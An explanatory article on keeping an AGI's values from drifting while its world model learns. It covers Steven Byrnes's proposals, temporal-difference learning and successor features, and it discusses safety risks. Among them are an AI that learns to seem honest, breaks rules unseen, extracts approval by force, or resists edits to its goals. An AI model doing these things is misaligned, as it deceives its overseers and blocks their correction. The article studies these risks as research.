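# Limiting the plasticity of values while knowledge and skills keep updating

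## Reward, values and world model in a brain-like learner

A learning agent, whether an animal or a computer program, changes with experience in both what it knows and what it wants. People change in both ways all their lives, and an artificial agent that learned continuously, as people do, presumably would too. This worries researchers in AI safety, who try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing harm, because an agent's goals might change after its makers have checked them. Some of these researchers have proposed making the agent's values change more slowly than its knowledge, or not at all. Whether that could work depends on how separate values and knowledge are inside the agent.

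Most of these proposals concern brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), a hypothetical machine that would use learning principles similar to the brain's. It would not have to simulate neurons or share human drives. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes it as a yet-to-be-invented kind of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". He expects its safety problems to be more like those of MuZero than those of the language models behind chatbots. MuZero is a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that learns a model of its game and plans with it.

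### Four parts of a learner

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. For example, a woman who is new to a town walks past the same side street each day on her way home from work. One evening she turns into it, finds a bakery and eats a warm bun.

Her *reward function* is the built-in rule that scores what happens to her. It scores rain down her neck a little below zero, and when she is hungry, it scores sugar on her tongue well above zero. She did not learn this rule and may not be able to state it. Her *world model* is the learned part that predicts what will happen and holds her concepts. After this evening, it includes a bakery and predicts that the side street leads there.

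The *value function*, or critic, is a learned estimate of how much future reward a state, a thought or a plan will bring. Standing at the corner gives her no reward, but the corner can acquire value because buns tend to follow. The *actor* is the learned part that selects what to do, here whether to turn or walk on. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), a survey of robot learning, explains that the critic estimates the value of the actor's choices, and the actor improves using the error in that estimate. "Model-based" means that the agent can also run a plan through its world model and use the critic to rate the result before acting.

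Value is a learner's estimate of the reward still to come, as distinct from the reward it receives now. The learner uses this estimate to make decisions.

### The temporal-difference update

The standard way to improve the guess is temporal-difference learning, for which Sutton gave the first formal results in 1988. Older methods compared a prediction with the eventual outcome. Temporal-difference methods compare each prediction with the one that comes just after it, so the learner needs no teacher and does not have to wait for the end of the story. The comparison yields an error, written δ:

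δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. V is the current value estimate. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The agent then moves its old estimate a small step in the direction of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The step size α is the learning rate.

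Suppose the corner starts with a value of 2, because side streets have been mildly interesting so far, and the bakery counter starts at 8, because bakeries elsewhere have been good. The wet walk between them gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1:

δ = −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 4.2

V(corner) = 2 + 0.1 × 4.2 = 2.42

The corner's value has already risen, although she has not eaten anything yet. A minute later she eats the bun, which gives a reward of 10, and the outing ends, so she expects no further reward. The error at the counter is 10 − 8 = 2, and the counter's value rises to 8.2.

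If she repeats the walk often enough, the counter's value approaches 10 and the corner's approaches −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. For a given town and way of behaving, these limits depend on the reward function and the discount factor, not on her starting guesses of 2 and 8. An agent's early values therefore offer little security by themselves, because with enough experience the update replaces them with the values the reward function implies.

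The learning rate, α, determines how fast this happens. With α = 0, the corner's value would stay at 2 no matter how good the buns were. With a constant α above zero, in a world with any randomness, the estimates keep shifting with the latest few experiences.

### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Byrnes has proposed how these parts map onto the brain. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. Those that do form what he calls the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The genome gives these regions their learning rules and general layout, but their adjustable connections begin at random, so their outputs are useless at first (a twitch, perhaps) and become useful only through experience. In the preceding post, *“Learning from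 scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes hypothesizes that these regions make up more than 90% of the brain's volume.

The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. It holds the instincts and reactions that evolution has encoded in the genome, such as goosebumps in the cold, and it sends reward and other training signals to the learning subsystem. On this view, the human cortex and the squirrel cortex run broadly similar learning algorithms but learn different skills, in large part because the human brainstem rewards social standing and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts.

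The division makes it hard to explain how a fixed reward rule can apply to learned concepts. A genome can wire a reflex to an innate detector because the detector's neurons sit in a predictable place. Mice, for example, have a circuit that triggers flight when a dark shape expands overhead. But a genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent debt or soy sauce. Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains for non-specialists. Each one sits in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal of the steering subsystem, using whatever cortical activity helps. There may be hundreds or thousands of them. One predicts tears, another predicts goosebumps, and another, the critic, predicts valence, which is how good or bad a thought is overall.

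A decision then goes roughly as follows. The cortex produces a thought, say "turn left for a bun". The valence predictor rates it. The steering subsystem either lets that rating stand or overrides it on the strength of its own information about pain, hunger or taste. A thought with a high final rating persists and starts to move muscles, while a thought with a low one fades and another takes its place. Whenever an override occurs, it also serves as the correct answer from which the predictor learns. So the reward function belongs to the steering subsystem, the value function largely to the striatum, and the actor and world model mostly to the cortex. (How well the evidence supports such a separation is a further matter.)

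A goal like getting out of debt is therefore learned, since it requires the concept of debt. But Byrnes holds that every human motivation, including noble ones, ultimately traces back to the steering subsystem. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the steering subsystem themselves. They could reward kindness, if they knew how to specify it, or the growth of a company's bank balance, which is much easier to specify.

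This account is one researcher's synthesis, and parts of it are disputed. Byrnes does not claim that the two-part account is original, and the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins gives a similar one. Byrnes also concedes that it resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 1970s which held that the brain evolved in layers, first a reptilian brain, then a limbic system, then a neocortex. He argues that his version does not depend on such an order, because he thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of both subsystems.

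Learning from scratch is the more serious point of dispute. Byrnes thinks evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject it, because they think the cortex has specialised innate machinery. Other researchers compare evolution to pretraining that the cortex has already been through at birth. If either group is right, the part of the brain that Byrnes treats as blank starts with some knowledge, and perhaps some likes and dislikes.

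The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to Byrnes but calls his theory "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 *Nature* paper in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had concentrated its special-purpose circuitry there. The essay also notes that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to separate compartments of a learning centre, and this fits the idea of many parallel training signals. Neither finding shows that the cortex starts out blank or that human Thought Assessors exist. The essay adds that the steering regions keep some plasticity through life, though far less than the neocortex, so even the brain's reward function may be only approximately fixed.

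### Learning without a deployment boundary

Developers do most of a language model's training before releasing it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that praising a model during a chat does not change its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is reading it from text in its input.

A brain-like AGI would have no such break between training and use. Suppose it has learned that higher prices usually reduce demand, and then reads that many studies find no job losses from minimum wages. It works out a more careful view that accommodates both, and builds on it from then on. In a language model, this would change the weights during training but only temporary activity during use. In a brain-like system, the same algorithm would run in both cases and have the same lasting effect. Byrnes compares a person without this ability to someone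 with complete anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories.

This is a problem for anyone who tests such systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, points out that after six months of use the model has different weights from the ones that evaluators examined. An operator can delete a harmful document from a chatbot's files, but can't so easily remove a change spread over millions of weights. Byrnes gives the human parallel of a newly sworn-in president who sincerely wants to resist corruption for a whole term. Handing the bank passwords to an honest accountant and keeping up with a level-headed friend may both help a bit, but the president has no guaranteed way to control what they will want later.

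Many researchers doubt that advanced AI will need to learn this way, because they expect large enough language models to manage with the knowledge they have stored. The Asterisk essay accepts that if these researchers are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. Drifting values could still be a problem, though, because other developers are trying to make language models update their weights during use.

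### Kampala and the pleasant new activity

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes distinguishes two learning processes that, he claims, run continuously in every person throughout life. The first updates a person's world model without changing her desires, as when she learns that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The second changes her desires. If she tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant, she gains a new desire to do it again. This process can also remove desires, as when a depressed person finds old pleasures unpleasant and stops wanting them.

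The fact about Kampala can still change what she does. If she already wanted to see Uganda's parliament, she now knows which city to go to. Similarly, if she hears that the bakery has closed and thinks one step ahead, she will stop turning at the corner, even though she likes buns as much as before. Choices depend on both beliefs and desires, so a change in behaviour is poor evidence that values have changed.

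Unlike these two experiences, many others change both knowledge and values. Someone who gets sick from a bad oyster learns a fact about oysters and also develops a revulsion to them. Byrnes's distinction still applies, because it is between learning processes, and one event can trigger both.

Byrnes considers interfering with the learning of desires because, as in the bakery arithmetic, the longer the value function learns, the more closely it matches the reward function, mistakes included. If the reward function counts human approval, a close enough match will make the agent want to extract approval by force. Byrnes calls switching off the learning that updates beliefs "out of the question", because an AGI must keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. Switching off the learning that updates desires, at least in some situations, seems less crazy to him, though he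 expects it to cause other trouble. The question is therefore whether a designer can slow or stop changes in what an agent wants while its world model keeps updating at full speed.

The answer may depend on where in the agent one takes the values to be, and there are four candidates.

- The reward function is the most obvious one. In the example it is the woman's built-in liking for sugar when hungry. Programmers can write such a rule once and leave it alone, but the value function that it trains will go on moving.
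- Preference weights exist in agents that predict features of what will follow and then multiply each feature by a number. If a plan leads to one bun and five minutes of rain, and the weights are 10 per bun and −0.4 per wet minute, the plan is worth 10 − 2 = 8. The values are the 10 and the −0.4, and everything else is prediction.
- The value function holds the 2.42 attached to the corner. It guides choices directly, but that number reflects both how much she likes buns and where the bakery happens to be. If someone froze it and the bakery then moved, an agent relying on that number alone would go on turning into an empty street.
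- Behaviour is what she can be seen to do, evening after evening. An observer can measure it without access to anything inside her. But she might turn at that corner for the buns, or she might do it to avoid a neighbour on the main road.

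## Proposals to stop or restrict changes to values

Byrnes uses "sculpting" for how learning fits an agent's desires ever more closely to its reward function. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which he published in August 2025, compares several ways of interrupting this process, including some of his own earlier ideas. All of them let the world model keep learning, but they differ in what they freeze and in what stops the learning of desires.

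### Stopping after a set time

The simplest method is to let the agent learn for a fixed period, then permanently set the learning rate of its value function to zero. In the bakery example, the street corner would keep the value it had when learning stopped, which would be 2.42 after one evening or nearly 8 after a hundred.

Machine-learning engineers use early stopping to limit overfitting, which happens when a model learns the quirks of its training data along with the broad pattern behind them. A model usually learns the pattern first, so stopping at the right moment keeps most of the pattern and few of the quirks. Early stopping would also work on desires if the desire that the designers intended were the broad pattern and the loopholes in the reward function were the quirks. As Byrnes reads him, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth described a similar hope in *Alignment by Default*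 (2020). An agent would adopt a simple model of human values, and noise in its training would keep it from adopting a more complicated model of exactly how its makers collected their data.

Byrnes doubts that the good desire is the simpler one. Suppose an AGI loses reward when it misleads people and they get annoyed. It might come to dislike either misleading people or getting caught. Both desires require it to track what the other person believes, so neither is obviously simpler. Byrnes is "pretty sure" that the dislike of getting caught would come first, because getting caught directly precedes the annoyance. The agent would then have a bad desire from the first update, so there would be no good moment to stop updating. He expects dropout and weight decay, two other standard remedies for overfitting, to fail for the same reason.

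Byrnes returned to the timing problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), where he imagines an AGI that wants the approval of a man named Hugh. The AGI might win that approval through good work at first and through deceit later, so a designer could try to freeze its desires in between. Byrnes thinks this probably wouldn't work either, because it is easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest.

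When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually add a restraint that looks similar, a penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Byrnes doesn't adopt this approach because it limits changes in behaviour but not necessarily in desires. For example, he wants to visit Paris but has never gone, so his past behaviour wouldn't reveal the desire, though the desire may still affect what he does next year. He also expects a useful AGI to invent plans that nobody has tried, which a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would hinder.

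### Inserting a desire and locking it

A designer who can't count on good desires arising by themselves could write one in. Byrnes described how in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), and his 2025 essay adds the lock. With "human flourishing" as the example, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Train the AGI in the ordinary way until its world model contains the concept of human flourishing, which it would need in order to understand people who use the phrase.
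2. Find the neurons that encode the concept. The AGI could watch YouTube videos while the designers record which neurons become active when someone says the words.
3. Check that these neurons don't merely encode the sound of the phrase, or people in videos saying it. The designers would study when else the neurons become active and what they connect to.
4. Edit the value function so that the concept has an extremely high value. Perhaps set the value of everything else to zero, to be safe.
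5. Switch off the learning of desires. Alternatively, and Byrnes thinks more realistically, let it continue under two restrictions: this desire can never fade, and no other desire can become comparably strong.

To show what such an edit might do, Byrnes asks the reader to imagine hearing the person they most admire call the moon awesome, perhaps while the reader is at an impressionable age or on a psychedelic. The reader becomes a passionate fan of the moon. They gaze at it more often, might collect moon-themed trading cards, and would volunteer for a NASA mission, though nobody had to teach them to like each of these things. In Byrnes's rough model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. If the moon has a value of 100, a poster on a wall has a value of 2, and the two count equally, a moon poster has a value of 51.

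The model also covers threats. When the moon fan imagines a supervillain blowing up the moon, the thought starts with a moon and ends without one, so its value falls and the idea feels bad. Byrnes suspects that this effect comes from something related to the V(s′) − V(s) part of temporal-difference learning, but he isn't sure of the details.

This additive structure would help to keep values fixed while knowledge grows. The lock applies to the value of one concept, and the world model works out what is relevant to it. If someone who loves the moon hears that NASA wants volunteers, a new plan becomes appealing even though the value they place on the moon hasn't changed. These values are part of the value function, but they act much like preference weights.

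Byrnes sees a similar plan in Wentworth's *Just Retarget the Search* (2022), and he also points to Seth Herd's *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024). Byrnes expects an AGI's beliefs and desires to be two connected but separate learned structures, because the source code would provide for both, whereas Wentworth expects one larger structure that contains both implicitly. If Wentworth is right, designers might still be able to find and replace a goal, but they could not lower the learning rate for desires alone.

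Byrnes called the plan mediocre from the start and listed several ways it could go wrong. The plan requires the AGI to understand human flourishing before it is willing and able to resist the edit. He hoped that this would happen, and that keeping the AGI isolated or letting it only watch and predict at first would help.

The designers also have fewer concepts to choose from than it seems. The desire "I am being helpful" might seem safer, for example, but would be hard to insert. To find that concept, the designers would have to observe the AGI while it was being sincerely helpful, and an AGI that was only pretending would behave the same way.

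Other desires could also compete with the inserted one. An agent needs to form new values for useful steps such as charging its battery, and the code does not firmly separate means from ends. The AGI might one day reflect on the meaning of life and decide that it preferred the means. A useful step normally gets less value than the goal it serves, so Byrnes hoped that flourishing would keep the highest value. The limit on rival desires in step 5 would enforce that ranking.

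Byrnes's *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, which explains the revisions to his introductory series, raises a further difficulty in reading an AGI's desires. The designers would be studying a model that may have millions of entries and never stops changing. Some entries might be as hard to put into words as the habits of a charismatic salesperson. If the designers kept pausing the AGI to inspect the model again, a less careful competitor could overtake them.

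### Learning only when people are present

A designer could also use gated updating, which stops and restarts the learning according to the situation. Byrnes thinks human compassion depends on gated updating.

Byrnes gives a thought experiment in which an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it will put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of one alien, who lives too far away to ever contact Earth. In exchange, Omega will keep 100,000 people from contracting HIV. Byrnes presses the button. The offers get worse every day, and by day ten the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though no one would ever know.

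An AGI in a laboratory might face a similar series of temptations. It bends a small rule, nobody notices, and it gets what it wanted. If its reward depends only on what its makers can observe, it learns that breaking rules unseen is good, and the violations grow.

Byrnes doesn't learn the same lesson from Omega's button, partly because he finds it unpleasant to think about the aliens suffering, and human reward depends partly on thoughts. The brain's innate machinery for recognising people would not respond to these aliens, which have no faces and talk by gurgling, so he also needs a learned detector.

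Byrnes proposes that the brainstem has crude innate detectors for things like faces, human voices and certain kinds of touch. A learned detector trains on their output and comes to respond to signs of other people in one's thoughts too. In symbols, its update is roughly:

w ← w + α × g × error

Here w stands for the detector's adjustable connections and α for its learning rate. The gate g is 1 when the innate detectors find a person and 0 when they don't. When g is 0, the detector stops learning but can still respond to the thought of a friend in another city, or of an alien, and set off the reactions that make their suffering unpleasant to think about. Without the gate, each such thought would count as a false alarm because no face or voice confirmed it, and the detector would gradually learn to ignore anyone who was absent.

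The gate protects a learned component that feeds into the reward function. The value function itself keeps learning, and it still receives the signal that harm to absent people is bad.

This is a hypothesis about the brain, and commenters on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* questioned how much it explains. One guessed that at least 1–5% of people would go on pressing Omega's button, and thought that the police and people's need for one another account for more good behaviour than social instincts do. Byrnes agreed, and said that he uses human kindness only to show that such motives are possible. Another commenter pointed out that for most of history people lived beside slaves, saw their suffering every day and had no objection. Byrnes replied that one would expect a learning agent to be indifferent by default, and that compassion is what needs explaining. Still, the slave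 owners had people in front of them, so on his account their detectors were free to learn, and this evidently doesn't guarantee that the learner becomes kind.

Blocking updates can also preserve a mistake. Byrnes connects his account to "trapped priors", a term the blogger Scott Alexander used in 2021. If just thinking about a spider causes strong fear, the brain may treat that fear as confirmation that spiders are dangerous. A person can then meet thousands of harmless garden spiders without becoming less afraid, and it may take carefully planned exposure therapy to change the reaction.

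By 2026 Byrnes thought he had read too much into the Omega example. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he stands by the description but says he had wrongly come to associate paused learning with kindness. People refuse Omega's offer because their reward depends on whether they believe the aliens are happy. Pausing learning, by itself, produces things like phobias and risk aversion. A gate might therefore preserve compassion in an agent that already had it, but the designers would still have to get the reward function right.

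### Agents that guard their own desires

An agent that understood itself could also decide to stop its own desires from changing. Byrnes, for example, has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, in which the agent avoids an experience because it foresees that the reward would give it a new desire. The agent's learning algorithm stays the same but never receives the experience.

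An AGI would also have more direct methods, since modifying code is much easier than brain surgery. It could change its own learning rates, build a successor that learns differently, or give itself a way to inspect each change to its desires and cancel it before it took effect.

Byrnes uses the example of a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war to show why an agent might resist changes to its values. The man is years into a disarmament project and making steady progress when someone offers him a psychedelic drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He will refuse because he wants the project to succeed. Nearly any goal about the distant future gives a similar reason to resist a change of goals. This is an example of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to find the same intermediate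 steps useful.

Byrnes thinks that an AGI would, as a strong default, protect its goals from change, but that this isn't inevitable. People are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades and say they have grown wiser. They care about more than future outcomes, and Byrnes thinks an AGI could have a similar mixture of motives. One commenter doubted that the human example would carry over to a far more intelligent agent, since ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The commenter added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had tried and failed to design a stable set of motives that would not protect itself.

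The same commenter gave an example suggesting that an agent would protect some desires better than others. Suppose the quickest way to work leads through a foul-smelling passage. Someone who hates the smell will happily plan to wear a mask, even though the mask stops the dislike from having any influence. A desire that concerns only the present moment gives no reason to reject a plan to get around it, but a desire about how the whole future should go does. An agent that guarded its own values might therefore keep its long-range ambitions and lose a scruple that it felt only as momentary discomfort.

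Whether this helps the designers depends on which desires the agent has when it starts to protect them. The agent may keep flaws in the reward function from corrupting good desires, but it may also keep the designers from correcting bad ones. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, uses the term "exploration hacking" for something similar. Byrnes finds the term too negative, since the same behavior can be good or bad.

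A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay favoured an AGI that would predict where a series of changes to itself was leading and refuse changes that would end in torture, but would not refuse a change merely to keep an arbitrary concept. The commenter thought that to avoid refusals of the second kind, the AGI would need decent values to begin with and some lasting motive to defer to human feedback.

### Too much sculpting or too little

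When learning continues, the main danger is specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, such as extracting approval by force. Byrnes compares the pull towards such solutions to a river's pull towards the sea. Designers can try to manage it, but they should expect the learning algorithm to find a way around their efforts that they didn't think of. They can still read the reward function in advance and ask which strategies it would rate highly, though only among strategies they can imagine.

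Stopping early removes some of this pressure, but it makes the agent harder to predict, because its desires then depend on which ones it happened to acquire first. That may depend on its training environment, quirks of its learning algorithm and even the random numbers used to start training. Any mistake in the agent's desires when they stop changing will also remain.

Byrnes considers this a minor risk. He thinks the major one is that the agent's concepts keep changing, so a locked desire may come to refer to something else. Some researchers expect that to end in human extinction, while others expect a gradual decline or a future that is good but could have been much better. Byrnes leans towards the worse outcomes but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

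The terms "under-sculpting" and "over-sculpting" suggest a right amount in the middle. One commenter objected that an agent can have both problems at once, so that even a good compromise wouldn't be enough.

Another commenter thought that the designers might not need a lock if they treated the reward function as a starting point and taught the AGI good values before it became superintelligent, much as parents raise children. Byrnes agreed that training matters but doubted that early lessons would last. A mouse that has learned to associate a smell with cheese will generally unlearn the association if the cheese stops coming. He also pointed to identical twins, whose personalities are about as similar when they grow up in different families in the same country as when they grow up together. He concluded that parents can't permanently shape a child's personality and values to any measurable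 extent. Personality is not quite the same as values, so the twins are weaker evidence about values. But if Byrnes is right, good values would have to come from a good reward function or some kind of lock, because the effects of upbringing alone would wear off.

### Byrnes's doubts and the hopeful replies

In 2023 Byrnes couldn't say whether the plan to insert a desire would lead to a good future, but he considered it the least bad plan he knew. By August 2025 he had become more pessimistic about it and offered no plan. That December, in *My AGI safety research*, he described inserting desires and designing a better reward function as two points on one spectrum. "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks," he wrote. His main objection to inserted desires was that they seemed to clash with continuous learning. It also unnerved him that no agent has ever had such a motivation system. He was no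 longer sure he stood by everything in one of his two 2025 essays on the subject.

In a 2026 essay, Byrnes describes the problem as a choice about a single value, such as the belief that torture is bad. If the designers don't lock it in, they can't predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock it in, they rule out moral growth and build something brittle. Byrnes found both options unacceptable and kept abandoning one approach for another. He eventually decided that the dilemma is a fact of life, since people would face the same choice about human values even if AGI were impossible.

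If he has to choose, he now mostly prefers to let the updates continue, because that is how people already live. He would trust the AGI to use its foresight to preserve what is important to it. He would also put off part of the problem by having the AGI help people think through their options before new technology transforms the world, though philosophical reflection alone might severely change the AGI's concepts.

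Some commenters on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* were more hopeful. One argued that Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, could already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral situations. This commenter thinks that much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning, which people first learn as knowledge and only later come to feel. For example, hardly anyone before the 18th century had utilitarian intuitions, but some people now feel them strongly. The task would then be to move good moral ideas from an AGI's world model into its value function, which requires the value function to keep learning. For truly new situations, the commenter knew of no general solution except to freeze both the values and the representations they depend on, which would also stop part of the world model from learning.

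Another commenter guessed that after a day's reflection, Byrnes's moral judgments would be closer to those of Claude 4 Opus, a model from 2025, than to those of most people. They still thought it would probably be bad to let an AI as poorly aligned as that model control the future.

Byrnes replied that today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating people. He expects later systems to depend much more on reinforcement learning, and brain-like AGI not to learn by this kind of imitation at all. He also thinks people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, such as a drive to copy those they admire. An AGI without such drives might learn what people value without coming to care about it. But he conceded that the first of these commenters might have found something he had missed, and said he had been thinking about it for days.

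## What exactly can be held fixed: reward, preference weights or learned value

To hold an agent's values fixed, a designer has to decide which numbers to stop changing. The value an agent assigns to a place, such as a corner near a bakery, can depend on its beliefs as well as its likes, so fixing the value function would freeze some of both.

The Bellman equation shows why. It defines the correct values, which temporal-difference learning approaches through experience. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, a neuroscience paper, gives the equation in full. For an agent that always takes the same action a in state s, it comes down to this:

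V(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and Σ sums over every possible next state. The correct value of a state therefore depends on the reward function, how the world works and how the agent behaves.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to food, which gives a reward of 10, and the right door leads to shelter, which gives a reward of 4. Opening a door gives no reward, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the episode ends once the agent is inside. The left door then has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the right door a value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the agent goes left.

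Now someone empties the food room. The agent likes food as much as before, but the correct value of the left door is 0. If the designer has set the value function's learning rate to zero, the stored values are still 9 and 3.6, and an agent that relies on them keeps walking into the empty room. Freezing the value function has preserved both the agent's liking for food and its outdated belief that there is food on the left.

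Freezing a value function also preserves the effects of old habits. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a value combines the rewards with the order in which they arrive, and that this order depends on both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings. If the agent used to wander for three extra steps before reaching the food, it would have learned a value of 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, for the left door. The frozen function would keep that value even after the agent learned to walk straight to the food.

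### Splitting value into predictions and preferences

Successor features are a clean formal way to separate what an agent expects from what it likes. They grew out of a 1993 proposal by Peter Dayan, in which an agent predicts how much time it will spend in each state and multiplies each prediction by the reward found there. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) extended this from states to features. A feature can be anything measurable about a moment, such as whether the agent is eating.

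The method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features. If φ is the list of features at some moment and w is the list of preference weights, then:

r = φ · w

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The value of a state is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. Since w is the same in every term, one can move it outside the sum:

V = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ·w

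E is the average over what might happen. The successor features, ψ, list the expected amount of each feature, with later amounts counting for less. The agent's predictions are therefore in ψ and its preferences in w. The agent can learn ψ by temporal-difference updates, using features in place of rewards.

In the example, let the two features be "food eaten" and "shelter reached", with weights of 10 and 4. ψ is (0.9, 0) at the left door and (0, 0.9) at the right door, which gives the same values as before, 9 and 3.6. When the food disappears and the agent updates its predictions, ψ at the left door becomes (0, 0). The weights don't change, and the agent goes right.

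| | Left door | Right door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the room is empty | 9 | 3.6 | left |
| Afterwards, with a frozen value function | 9 | 3.6 | left |
| Afterwards, with fixed weights and updated predictions | 0 | 3.6 | right |

Barreto and colleagues point out that when either the world or the reward changes, an agent built this way has to relearn only the part affected. They mostly used this to change the agent's goals, whereas a safety designer would want to keep the goals fixed and update the predictions. In their navigation and robot-arm experiments, the surroundings stayed the same, and the agent kept its predictions and swapped its weights when the goals changed. Other researchers have since let the surroundings change too. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026), for instance, the agent adapts to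 changing surroundings mainly through its features and predictions, not its reward weights.

Fixing the weights doesn't make the predictions update any faster. Suppose the agent can discover that the room is empty only by going there, and it learns by temporal-difference updates with a learning rate of 0.1. On each visit, its prediction for the room shrinks by a tenth, and its prediction for the door follows with a delay. The agent would enter the empty room 20 times before the left door's value fell below 3.6. An ordinary value function learning at the same rate would take just as long. An agent with a good world model could adapt much sooner, because it could recalculate ψ after seeing the empty room once.

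People seem to have some of the same trouble. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes experiments in which people had difficulty revising their choices after the transitions between states changed, as one would expect if they relied on stored predictions of this kind.

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, went a step further and gave the workings of the world their own weights, p. The value then has three factors:

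Q = pᵀ τ w

Here Q is the value of an action, w holds the preferences, p describes the current conditions, and τ is a learned table that connects the two. The raised T means that p is written as a row. For a drone, p might describe the wind. If the wind changed, the agent would change p and leave w alone. But if the agent learned τ under other conditions, the formula applies the new conditions correctly only to the first step. The possible error grows with the distance between the old and new p.

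In a small grid world with unfamiliar combinations of goals and conditions, this method had a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for an earlier successor-feature method. That is encouraging, but the framework requires every new condition to be a mixture of patterns that the features already cover, so no p could describe a world that started to work in a truly new way.

### Choosing the features

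Barreto and colleagues say that their assumption about reward isn't restrictive, because one can always make the reward itself a feature. This is true, but it wouldn't help hold values fixed. The reward feature would have a weight of 1, and everything the agent cared about would be inside the calculation of the feature, so locking the weight wouldn't protect any of it.

A less extreme choice of features can cause the same failure. In Dayan's original version of the door example, the features are places. The agent predicts "I will be in the left room", and the weight on that room is 10. When the food disappears, the prediction is still correct, because going left still leads to the left room, but the weight is out of date. Locking the weights would keep the left door's value at 9, just as freezing the value function would. Barreto and colleagues mention that a weight may reflect how available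 a thing is as well as how desirable it is. For a lock on weights to work, the designer needs features that describe what the agent wants and leave out where it usually finds it.

Some preferences don't fit a weighted sum. If bread is worth something only with butter, the designer can add a third feature, "bread and butter together", and give it its own weight. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) confirms that this works for combinations within a single moment. But for amounts that build up over time, ordinary successor features allow only weighted sums. A robot handing out treats to two children might give ten to the first and none to the second, or five to each. Leaving discounting aside, the two plans tie if every treat has the same weight. A preference for equal shares depends on the final totals, so no weight on a single treat can express it. This is a serious gap because fairness is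 a common value.

*Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more flexible variant. The agent predicts how likely each possible combination of features is and can apply any scoring rule, linear or not, to those combinations. A designer would then hold the scoring rule fixed instead of a list of weights. But the rule still scores one moment at a time and needs the right features.

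A main limitation of the method, according to *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that it needs reward features defined in advance, and these could miss important aspects of the environment. Any feature left out in effect has a weight of zero. If the designers of the two-door agent forgot to include "steps on the cat", the agent would step on the cat whenever that was the shortest way to the food. Features that were right at the start may also stop fitting the world as the agent's concepts change.

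Byrnes's model of human motivation runs into a similar problem. In *Valence & Normativity*, he treats the appeal of a thought as roughly a weighted sum over the concepts in it. But someone who dislikes a rival will enjoy the thought of defeating that rival, even though the thought contains the disliked concept. Byrnes answers that "the rival as a target of my indignation" is a separate concept with a positive value. This keeps the sum intact but adds another concept that needs a value. An agent that keeps learning will form many such concepts, and nobody can list them in advance.

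### Why Byrnes thought values must keep updating

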